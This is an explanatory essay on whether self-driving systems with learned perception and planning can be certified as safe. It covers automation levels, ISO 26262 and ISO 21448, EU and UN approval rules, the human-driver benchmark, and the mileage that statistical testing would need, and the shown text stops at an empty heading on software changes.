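# Can self-driving systems built on learned perception and planning be certified as safe?

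## What does it mean to certify a driving system, and why are learned parts a problem?

A self-driving system is hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car in place of a human driver. Today's systems rely on neural networks to recognise what is on the road and, increasingly, to decide how to respond. A network's behaviour comes from training on large collections of data rather than from rules written by people. Certifying a driving system roughly means that someone with the authority to do so declares it safe enough for public roads, though countries differ on who makes the declaration and what it covers.

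A common argument holds that learned systems cannot pass without a human in charge:

1. Regulators will not approve higher levels of automation without a demonstrable error bound, meaning an upper limit on how often the system fails dangerously, stated with its confidence level and assumptions.
2. Systems with learned components cannot supply such a bound.
3. So regulators can approve only supervised or conditional automation, in which a human stays responsible.

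To use made-up numbers, an error bound might be fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours on dry motorways in daylight, with 95% confidence. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that nobody can build a capable system without learned parts. This assumption is easy to accept. In *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards*, a report for a European research project, Camus (2019) judged object recognition nearly impossible without techniques such as neural networks.

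### Who drives at each level

The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and usually called J3016. It sorts driving features by how the human and the system divide the work, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever a person could). Three of these levels matter for the argument.

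| Level | While the system is on | When it fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, supervised | The system steers, brakes and accelerates; the driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses | The driver steps in, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional | The system does all the driving; the human need not watch | The system asks the human to take over, and the human must respond |
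| 4, high | The system does all the driving; anyone aboard is a passenger | The system brings the car to safety by itself |

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the levels more bluntly for car buyers, as "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

These are roles, so someone who neglects the road to read a phone behind a Level 2 system is still the driver. The manufacturer chooses both the level and the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which it designs the feature. SAE International notes that a shuttle on a fenced airport track can be Level 4 with fairly simple technology, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A higher-level system therefore isn't necessarily harder to make safe, although people in this debate tend to assume it is.

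J3016 imposes no requirements. Permission to sell a car comes from national or European law, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) compares the two main models in its *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. Under type approval, the European model, an authority checks a type of vehicle against the rules before anyone may market it. Under self-certification, the US model, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply and starts selling. NHTSA issues no approvals, but says it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

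ETSC's comparison, which predates the UN rules of June 2026, lists European rules for automated driving systems but "None" for the US. A US carmaker could thus certify full compliance with the federal standards even though none of them addressed how well the car drives itself. The regulator in Premise 1, who withholds permission until the evidence arrives, fits Europe far better than the US.

### One pedestrian, at dusk

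Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, and a woman in a dark coat steps out from between two parked vans, 20 metres ahead. The driving system has to respond in four steps. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into objects, in this case a person 20 metres away, moving left. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, here hard braking in lane. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Full braking from that speed takes about 12 metres on a dry road, which leaves about 8 metres, or a little over half a second, for the first three steps.

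At Level 2, the driver is responsible for braking. At Levels 3 and 4, the system is responsible, and the two levels do not differ for this event. Under J3016, a Level 3 system requests help early enough for the human to respond properly, but half a second is far too short. The system also cannot request help with a pedestrian it has not detected.

This counts against the argument's conclusion that Level 3 systems can be approved along with Level 2. Inside its ODD, a Level 3 system needs the same evidence about seeing pedestrians as a Level 4 system. A manufacturer can choose an easier ODD, such as motorways, which have few pedestrians, or daylight only, which excludes dusk. But under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features are expected to monitor and enforce their own limits, so a car with a daylight-only feature has to detect reliably that the light has faded.

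The design determines how much of this chain is learned. A modular system has a separate part for each step. Perception is learned, prediction often is, and planning may be hand-written, learned or a mixture. Control usually uses classical algorithms, which traditional safety standards handle well, according to Camus. If the car fails to brake, engineers can check whether the list of detected objects includes the woman.

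In an end-to-end system, training optimises the whole route from sensor data to a driving action or planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach from early networks that turned a camera image directly into a steering command to recent ones that output a trajectory for a controller to follow. Many recent systems keep some internal structure, such as an overhead map of occupied space, so an assessor may still be able to look for something like a pedestrian in it. But training shapes that structure to serve the final plan. Guan and colleagues warn that failures can be harder to debug than in a modular system, and that joint training can produce shortcuts, where the network relies on the car's own motion and underuses what the cameras show.

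A vision-language-action model adds text to the same loop, so it can take spoken or written instructions and explain its driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined SimLingo, a research system of this type that drives in a simulator, and found that passengers can give dangerous instructions, a class of hazard that older designs lack. If a passenger says "hurry up" as the woman steps out, the system has to refuse. The explanation is also not a reliable record of what caused the braking. Guan and colleagues list mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks of these models.

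### How carmakers assure ordinary electronics

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related vehicle electronics, deals with harm from malfunctions. For an electronic brake controller, engineers first list hazards, such as unintended full braking at motorway speed. They rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how likely the driver is to avert the harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Each hazard gets a safety goal, which the engineers refine into requirements, then an architecture, then units of code. They test in the reverse order, from individual units up to the whole system. An assessor can then trace any hazard to the code and tests that deal with it.

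ISO 26262 accounts for the human driver through its controllability rating. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines controllability through the "timely reactions of the driver", which presupposes an attentive driver. An engineer who can count on a supervising driver may rate a hazard as easier to control and end up with a lower ASIL. A system without a driver can't get a lower ASIL this way. The standard's rating method therefore accounts for some of the attraction of Level 2, whether or not real drivers pay attention.

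ISO 26262 does contain numerical failure targets, but only for random hardware faults, such as a chip that dies in service. Texas Instruments (2020) gives the limit for ASIL D as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. That works out at

$$10 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-8} \text{ failures per hour,}$$

or one in a hundred million hours. For ASIL B and C the limit is ten times looser.

Software has no such target. The standard treats a bug as a systematic fault, and Rajaram (2020), writing for the same chipmaker, explains that engineers manage systematic faults through rigorous development and leave them out of the failure-rate calculation. This is because a chip fails at a random moment, whereas a bug is in every copy of the program from the first day and appears whenever an input triggers it. So the standard requires more rigour at higher ASILs. Its software part contains 75 techniques,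 according to a count in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). It recommends one of them, independent parallel redundancy, at ASIL C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. Following all 75 techniques still does not give a company a failure rate for its code.

The software in ordinary cars never came with a proven error bound. If premise 1 were a general principle of vehicle safety, no car with electronic brakes could have met it. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that engineers accept process in place of a number because the process lets them check the code against a complete statement of what it should do. It isn't clear what process is worth without that statement.

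### When nothing is broken

In the dusk street example, the camera and chip work and the program runs exactly as written, but the network does not detect the pedestrian. This is not a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term, and the standard expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope (ISO, 2011).

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this case. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise because a fault-free system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Camus describes the method in the 2018 version, which preceded the full standard of 2022. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe or hazardous, and by whether they are known or unknown. Dark coats at dusk, for example, may be an unknown hazard until a test drive or simulation reveals the problem.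 The developers then either improve the function, perhaps with better night cameras, or restrict its use. They repeat this process until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Developers are to reduce the unknown hazards as far as they can "with an accepted level of effort", and they set a validation target. This is difficult because nobody can list the unknown hazards that remain, so any figure for the remaining risk has to come from sampling situations on the road or in simulation.

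### What training takes away

The first problem is specifying what a learned component should do. Salay and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 assumes a complete description of each component's behavior, and that a training set can't be one because it is a finite set of examples. Engineers can easily write the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians," and connect it to a hazard, but no one can state a rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. They can state partial rules. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, engineers can filter out taller detections as false alarms, but this doesn't help the system detect a woman in a dark coat.

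Traceability is also lost, because a network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights, and no particular weight belongs to any particular requirement. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 gives for individual software units do not apply to learned components at all. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because one of the lost techniques is a minor rule against reusing variable names, and several important techniques still apply, such as deliberately injecting faults (for a network, by breaking connections or changing weights at random). The more serious problem is that a reviewer can't read a network and confirm that it meets its requirements.

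End-to-end designs make this problem worse because the units that form inside the network can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs, but much of the research that Guan and colleagues surveyed has pursued them.

It is also hard to predict from tests how a learned component will behave on the road. With ordinary code, engineers can group inputs into classes that the program treats alike and test a few from each. This is harder with networks. Camus reproduces a case in which a network recognised a bus in one image but failed on a slightly altered copy. Unlike ordinary code, a learned component has a measured error rate, but that rate applies to scenes like those in the test set, where dangerous scenes are rare. Guan and colleagues cite a benchmark, Fail2Drive, that pairs driving scenes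 with shifted versions of them. Strong models can do much worse on the shifted scenes, and the overall driving score doesn't show the drop.

Salay and colleagues proposed adapting ISO 26262 to learned components rather than keeping them off the road. Where no one could write a complete specification, they would instead require specified training data, measures of how well the data cover the task, and redundancy at high ASILs. Salay and Czarnecki then worked through the standard's software part requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), and ISO published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. Learned components do not fit ISO 26262, but that standard is only one method of assurance, and premise 2 depends on the much stronger claim that no method will work.

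### Vehicle, process or model

A certificate could cover a vehicle, the manufacturer's process, or the trained model itself. Certifying a vehicle means establishing that this type of car meets certain requirements within its ODD, and the evidence is largely how the car behaves. To certify the process, an auditor looks at how the company finds hazards, controls changes and reacts to incidents. Most of what ISO 26262 offers for software is of this kind. Certifying the model would mean establishing a property of it, such as "misses at most one pedestrian in a million under these conditions".

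Good evidence about one of these may be weak evidence about another. A network may miss the woman in one camera frame and find her in the next without any harm. Even if it never misses anyone, the car can still hit her if the planner brakes too late. A fleet could also build up an excellent safety record even though nobody can prove anything about its network.

The argument in premises works only if both premises are about the same thing. Premise 2 is most convincing for the trained model, but Premise 1 is about what authorities demand, and they approve vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, for instance, that the UN rules of June 2026 rest on a safety case and an audited safety management system. If authorities want evidence about the vehicle and the company, they might still approve a car that uses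 a network without a provable bound, though approval alone would not show that the car is safe.

The distinction matters in practice when software is updated. If a manufacturer retrains its network and sends the result to cars already on the road, the cars and the audited process stay the same, but the model changes. Salay and colleagues note that two training runs can produce networks that behave alike but differ widely in structure, which makes it difficult to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Aviation authorities face the same difficulty as they draft rules for learned software.

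## Do regulators require a proven error bound?

The first premise is that regulators will not approve higher levels of automation without a demonstrable error bound. This is a claim about the law, so most of it can be checked against the legal texts. It could mean that the law sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures and requires the manufacturer to prove that its system, including the neural network, stays below that rate. Or it could mean that the law requires only good reasons to believe that the car is no more dangerous than one with a human driver. A company that relies on neural networks would find the first requirement far harder to meet.

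### What Europe asks of a vehicle without a driver

A regulator as strict as Premise 1 describes should be easiest to find in Europe, where an authority must approve a vehicle before it is sold. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a vehicle with no driver can get type approval. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. Level 3 cars, which can hand the driving back to a human, go through UN Regulation 157 instead. European law has had a route for approving driverless vehicles since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the argument's conclusion that only systems with a responsible human can pass.

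The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, which the European Commission defines as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

The limit is thus relative to a human driver in the same ODD. A shuttle that circles a hospital at 20 km/h is compared with a human driving a similar shuttle there, not with average traffic. Because the definition covers overall risk, a vehicle that protects its passengers much better than a human driver would, but pedestrians slightly worse, could apparently still pass. The definition also doesn't specify how well the human drives, which matters a good deal because real traffic includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

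The manufacturer has to turn this comparison into something it can check. It defines acceptance criteria, which say how much risk may remain, and derives from them the targets that its testing has to reach. It must take into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote then offers a figure. Going by accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, a manufacturer could consider a criterion of

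$$10^{-7} \text{ fatalities per hour of operation,}$$

or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death in 400 million kilometres.

This is the closest the regulation comes to the bound in Premise 1, and it isn't very close. The footnote describes the figure as indicative and allows the manufacturer to use other metrics and methods, as long as it can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk. The figure also applies to the vehicle as a whole, so it doesn't limit how often the network may miss a pedestrian.

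The regulation's information document, which the applicant fills in, gives Premise 1 more support. Its headings include the acceptance criteria, the choice of scenarios, the methods, the results and the "uncertainty of the results". A manufacturer that completes every heading carefully has written down most of an error bound. But the uncertainty heading doesn't require a statistical confidence level, and the manufacturer picks the limit itself.

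The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then examines this argument. It audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses whether the simulation tools are credible, and uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to verify that the company does what its documents describe. It may also test any of the performance requirements itself. If the evidence satisfies the authority, the remaining risk counts as acceptable under the regulation and the vehicle type can enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The approval is a legal judgment on a reviewed argument and does not require anyone to have measured the risk to a particular precision.

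The regulation does cover missed detections, such as a network failing to detect a woman in a dark coat at dusk, which are the failure that most worries critics of neural networks. Its definition of operational safety gives "false/missed detection" as an example of the shortcomings that must not create unreasonable risk, even when nothing has broken. But the manufacturer can deal with this hazard at the level of the vehicle, for example by adding a second type of sensor, lowering the speed or excluding dusk from the ODD, and doesn't have to prove how often the network alone would miss her.

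### The cut-in test

The regulation also gives exact numbers in the traffic scenarios a vehicle has to handle, most clearly when another vehicle cuts into its lane.

Suppose a vehicle has cut in front of a driverless car, and the car is closing on it at a relative speed of $v$. The time to collision is the gap between them divided by $v$. The car takes $\rho$ seconds to start an emergency stop, and its brakes take another $\tau$ seconds to build up to the full deceleration $\beta$.

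During the first delay, the car closes $v\rho$ metres. The build-up has almost the same effect as no braking for half of $\tau$ and full braking for the other half, so it costs a further $v\tau/2$ metres. Braking away the speed difference takes $v^2/(2\beta)$ metres. Dividing the sum by $v$ gives the shortest time to collision at which the car can still avoid a crash by braking:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

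For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes $\beta = 6$ m/s², $\rho = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.3$ s. At a relative speed of 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, that gives

$$\frac{16.67}{2 \times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2} = 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 \text{ s,}$$

which is a gap of about 27 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in with more time to spare than this, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the driverless car has to avoid the collision whatever the weather or light. With standing passengers, whom hard braking would throw to the floor, the assumed deceleration drops to 2.4 m/s² and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres.

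Under the separate rules for pedestrians, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town or on a rural road has to avoid anyone who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden from view, the car only has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. The woman who steps out from between two parked vans counts as hidden, so a car doing 50 km/h could hit her at 30 km/h and still meet the requirement for this scenario.

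An authority can check such requirements on a test track, but they don't bound the system's error rate. The formula specifies what the car must do once it detects the other vehicle, but doesn't account for how often the network fails to detect it. A system that fails in one cut-in out of a thousand would be unacceptable on a public road, yet it has a 90% chance of passing a hundred test runs in a row ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$).

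A manufacturer may depart from the listed numerical parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from vehicles in service.

### A limit on numbers

The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles. They need exemptions from some of the ordinary type-approval rules, which they get through a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the EU. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, where a car finds its own space, but the cap still applies to shuttles, robotaxis and driverless trucks.

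The cap partly serves as an error bound, whether or not anyone designed it to, because it limits the harm if the safety argument is wrong. Suppose all 1,500 vehicles of a type drove day and night for a year. They would cover about 13 million hours, with 1.3 expected deaths at the footnote's rate. If the manufacturer's safety argument were wrong and the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be 13. That would be a disaster, but a limited one, and the authorities would probably step in well before the end of the year.

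The European Commission says the EU lifted the cap because parking systems are ready for large-scale production and international rules for steering and braking now cover the cars concerned. It does not cite better statistics. It did add technical requirements. The manufacturer must set a top speed of no more than 30 km/h, and the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, which is stricter than the braking formula. Testers place objects behind curves and on ramps to see if the car stops.

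No finite set of tests could establish the bound of zero that "all collisions" seems to imply. The manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object" (the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to), and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. For everything other than parking, the amendment does not change the definition of unreasonable risk, the footnote or the cut-in formula.

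### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the US. Both regulations apply whether or not the car may ask a human to take over.

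GTR 26 doesn't bind carmakers directly, although news reports called the rules adopted. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the US, established it by consensus vote on 24 June, with three abstentions, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and to give its reasons in writing if it concludes that it cannot.

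Regulation 185 has not yet been adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so no authority can grant an approval under it before the end of January 2027.

The rules require an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, test environments that meet strict credibility criteria, continuous monitoring after sale, and a recorder for safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that commented on the draft, regulators can review the management system and the safety case and may run confirmatory tests. Once the vehicles are on the road,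 the manufacturer must promptly notify authorities of critical events and report periodically on broader trends.

Monitoring could in principle supply the figures that are missing at the time of approval. Deaths are too rare to give an early warning, so researchers look for measurable precursors. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises work that the European Commission presented in October, which used recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are decent results for such simple measures, but it isn't clear that they would carry over to a driverless car, which may keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit one it fails to detect.

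According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that the system may not pose an unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This principle specifies no failure rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft emphasises the safety case rather than a single bright-line performance metric. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

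### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The answer then depends on what the human benchmark means. The drafters worked on an explanation, and one proposed version appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. It treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and requires manufacturers to explain how they apply it. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, consider the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine the two. The proposal does not rank these approaches.

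The choice can change whether a system passes. In the earlier example, a pedestrian at dusk is 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A reference driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² would travel 14 metres before braking and hit her at about 35 km/h. A driving system that hits her at 30 km/h has done better than this driver.

But a careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h beside a row of parked vans in poor light. At that speed, the driver would stop in about 19 metres, before reaching her. The system that hit her at 30 km/h now looks much worse than a human. The two comparisons assume the same reaction time and brakes, and differ only in the speed they assume a careful driver would choose.

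Crash statistics don't solve this problem, because a manufacturer that leaves drunk drivers in its reference data has an easier target than one that removes them. The proposed guidance therefore calls for appropriate selection, processing and interpretation of such data. Official guidance is unlikely to set a fixed threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the May 2026 draft explains the requirements without introducing new obligations. A later version went to the World Forum in November.

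The required level of safety is also disputed. In comments on draft EU rules, ETSC objected that criteria based on decades-old national data could make a particular place less safe. It wants manufacturers to use recent data for the area and service in question, and to improve on current safety there. It argues that a benchmark that only preserves the status quo does nothing to help Europe meet its targets for reducing harm on the roads. ETSC's position calls for a stricter target, but it doesn't depend on a proof about neural networks and leaves open how to show that a system has met the target.

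### China, Britain and the United States

China helped draft the UN rules. In June, its industry ministry said that mandatory national standards would build on GTR 26 and add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The national standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. Of the large markets, China seems the most likely to rely on specific technical tests. With more tests like the cut-in test, an authority would learn more about what a car can do, but still not how rarely it fails.

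Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human drivers as its safety benchmark and sets no failure rate. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they improve road safety.

The benchmark was contested before Parliament considered it. The Scottish Law Commission, which worked on the reform with its counterpart for England and Wales, set out views on three candidates: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of those consulted thought all three were too low, and there were also calls for any standard to be measurable. Parliament chose a standard that people can readily understand and left the question of how to measure it for later.

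The United States is the hardest case for Premise 1 because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. American law also uses the term "unreasonable risk", but Consumer Reports points out that it mostly applies through NHTSA's powers over defects and non-compliance, once vehicles are already on the road. The US regulator usually has to find an unreasonable risk after sale, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to show the absence of unreasonable risk before sale.

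States fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires permits to test and to deploy driverless cars, so a company that can sell a vehicle under federal law may still need the state's permission to run it there.

The US voted for GTR 26, and NHTSA is preparing new guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a notice of 31 July 2026 opened a year of public comment on possible chapters of the guidance, including safety cases, safety management systems and testing methods. The guidance will be voluntary, so even if it follows the UN model and describes a good safety case, American companies will have no federal duty to submit one.

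### Flexible, or merely vague?

Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but argues that it is insufficient without objective criteria. A manufacturer needs such criteria to certify that it complies, and NHTSA needs them to judge whether it does. Otherwise, safety cases could end up "functioning as unreviewed self-attestations". The organisation wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess safety cases independently. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Without that distance, no one can calculate a failure rate from crash counts, let alone put a bound on it.

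The public also seems to want something more concrete. In the organisation's December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human would, and another 20% supported it somewhat. Such a test would examine the learned part of the system more directly than any of the European scenarios. Someone would still have to set a pass mark and decide which people and objects to show the car.

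François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party responsible for the first global rules for driverless vehicles, says in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that early predictions of widespread automated driving did not come true, and that the new framework breaks the deadlock. He says its value is that it replaces separate national approaches with common rules, which gives manufacturers certainty and lets them expand across markets. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, says in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the rules set uniform requirements without favouring a technology or a particular use.

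There are good practical reasons to require a safety case rather than rely on a maximum failure rate or fixed tests. The rules cover small passenger cars, city buses and heavy trucks, and a single maximum failure rate per hour would be too lax for some and unachievable for others. Fixed tests are also a weak check on a system that learns, because engineers can train a network on the published scenarios until it passes, without making it much better at anything else. A safety case requires the company to explain why its evidence covers the roads where the car will actually drive.

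But this argument is against a single number or a fixed list of tests, and Consumer Reports asks mainly for criteria and independent review. A regulator could let each manufacturer choose its metric, make it commit to a value in advance, and have outsiders check the result. The EU regulation already does some of this through its acceptance criteria, validation targets and spot checks. The worry about self-attestation is therefore strongest in the US, where no federal authority has to read the safety case before the car goes on sale. It is weaker under Regulation 185, which requires an authority to be satisfied first.

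It has some force there too, since a review depends on the reviewer's competence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked during the drafting whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also bind those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that it would bind only the authority granting the approval. Countries under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer relying on a generous reading of "careful" could apply to whichever authority is most likely to accept it. A shared numerical threshold would make this harder. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA treats the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems about right, since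 the UN experts, for instance, have only started to discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own.

### The premise that survives

The strong form of Premise 1 is therefore wrong as a description of the law. The European, UN, British and American rules do not require a manufacturer to prove a maximum failure rate for its vehicle, let alone for its neural network. It is reasonable to argue that they should, but that is a proposal to change the rules, and it can't explain why regulators would refuse a learned system under the current ones.

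Regulators in Europe require something weaker than a proven error bound, as will regulators wherever Regulation 185 takes effect. To get an automated driving system approved, the manufacturer must give the authority a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as the human benchmark within its operational design domain (ODD). This applies to Level 3 as well as Level 4, so a company has no reason to expect an easier examination just because a human might take over later.

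Matching competent and careful drivers is still a demanding requirement. They very rarely kill anyone, so a manufacturer that claims to match them is making a claim about very rare events, even if the law sets no number. A manufacturer that adopts the European footnote has to support a figure of one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would need more than two years to drive that many hours once.

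## Can test driving and simulation demonstrate a low enough failure rate?

Ten million hours without a death would not show that a system kills at most once per ten million hours on average. A system with exactly that death rate has a 37% chance of running that long without killing anyone, and one twice as dangerous has a 14% chance. To support the claim, a test has to be long enough that a system with a higher death rate than claimed would very probably have killed someone.

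### Thirty million hours without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of no deaths in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

After $T$ hours without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is $3/T$. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no deaths in that time would have been less than 5%. The probability that the system is safe also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

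For the European footnote's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the test needs

$$T = \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million hours,}$$

or 1.2 billion kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would need almost seven years.

One death raises the upper limit to about $4.7/T$, so the fleet would have to drive 47 million hours to support the same claim. With two deaths, it would have to drive 63 million hours.

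A system that only just meets the target will also usually fail the test. It kills three people on average in 30 million hours, so it has only a 5% chance of completing them without a death. A system ten times safer has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore has to build a system much safer than the target to have a good chance of demonstrating that it meets the target.

### The RAND calculation

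The best-known calculation of this kind is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as an independent trial in which the car avoids a fatal failure with probability $R$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the car is at least this reliable is $C = 1 - R^n$, so

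$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. The European figure, which is set per hour of driving, is stricter. At 25 mph it equals about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer would need about 750 million miles without a death to support a claim that its system meets it.

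Kalra and Paddock also calculated what happens when cars do fail, and when the claim is that they are better than humans:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
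| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The requirement grows so quickly because an estimate of a rate is only as good as the number of events behind it. To measure a death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. To show an improvement, they have to distinguish two small rates, and the distance they need depends on the square of the difference between them. For a system that really is 20% better than humans, and a test with an 80% chance of detecting this,

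$$n = 0.872 \times 10^{-8} \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{1.09 \times 10^{-8} - 0.872 \times 10^{-8}} \right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles.}$$

The 1.645 corresponds to the 95% confidence and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, that chance drops to 50%. If the system is only 5% better than humans, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

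Even these figures are optimistic, because they rely on the assumption that the rates for human drivers are known and fixed. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before they put cars on sale. That conclusion depends heavily on fleet size. In a commentary from the same year, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the required death-free miles in six weeks. But 10,000 driverless cars on public roads are already a large deployment, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

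The table's figures for injuries and crashes are more encouraging, because a fleet can bound those rates within a few million miles. But the rates are useful evidence about deaths only if the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is roughly the same for machines as for people, and it might not be. A cautious system could avoid nearly all minor collisions in city traffic and still, very rarely, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

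### When the software changes

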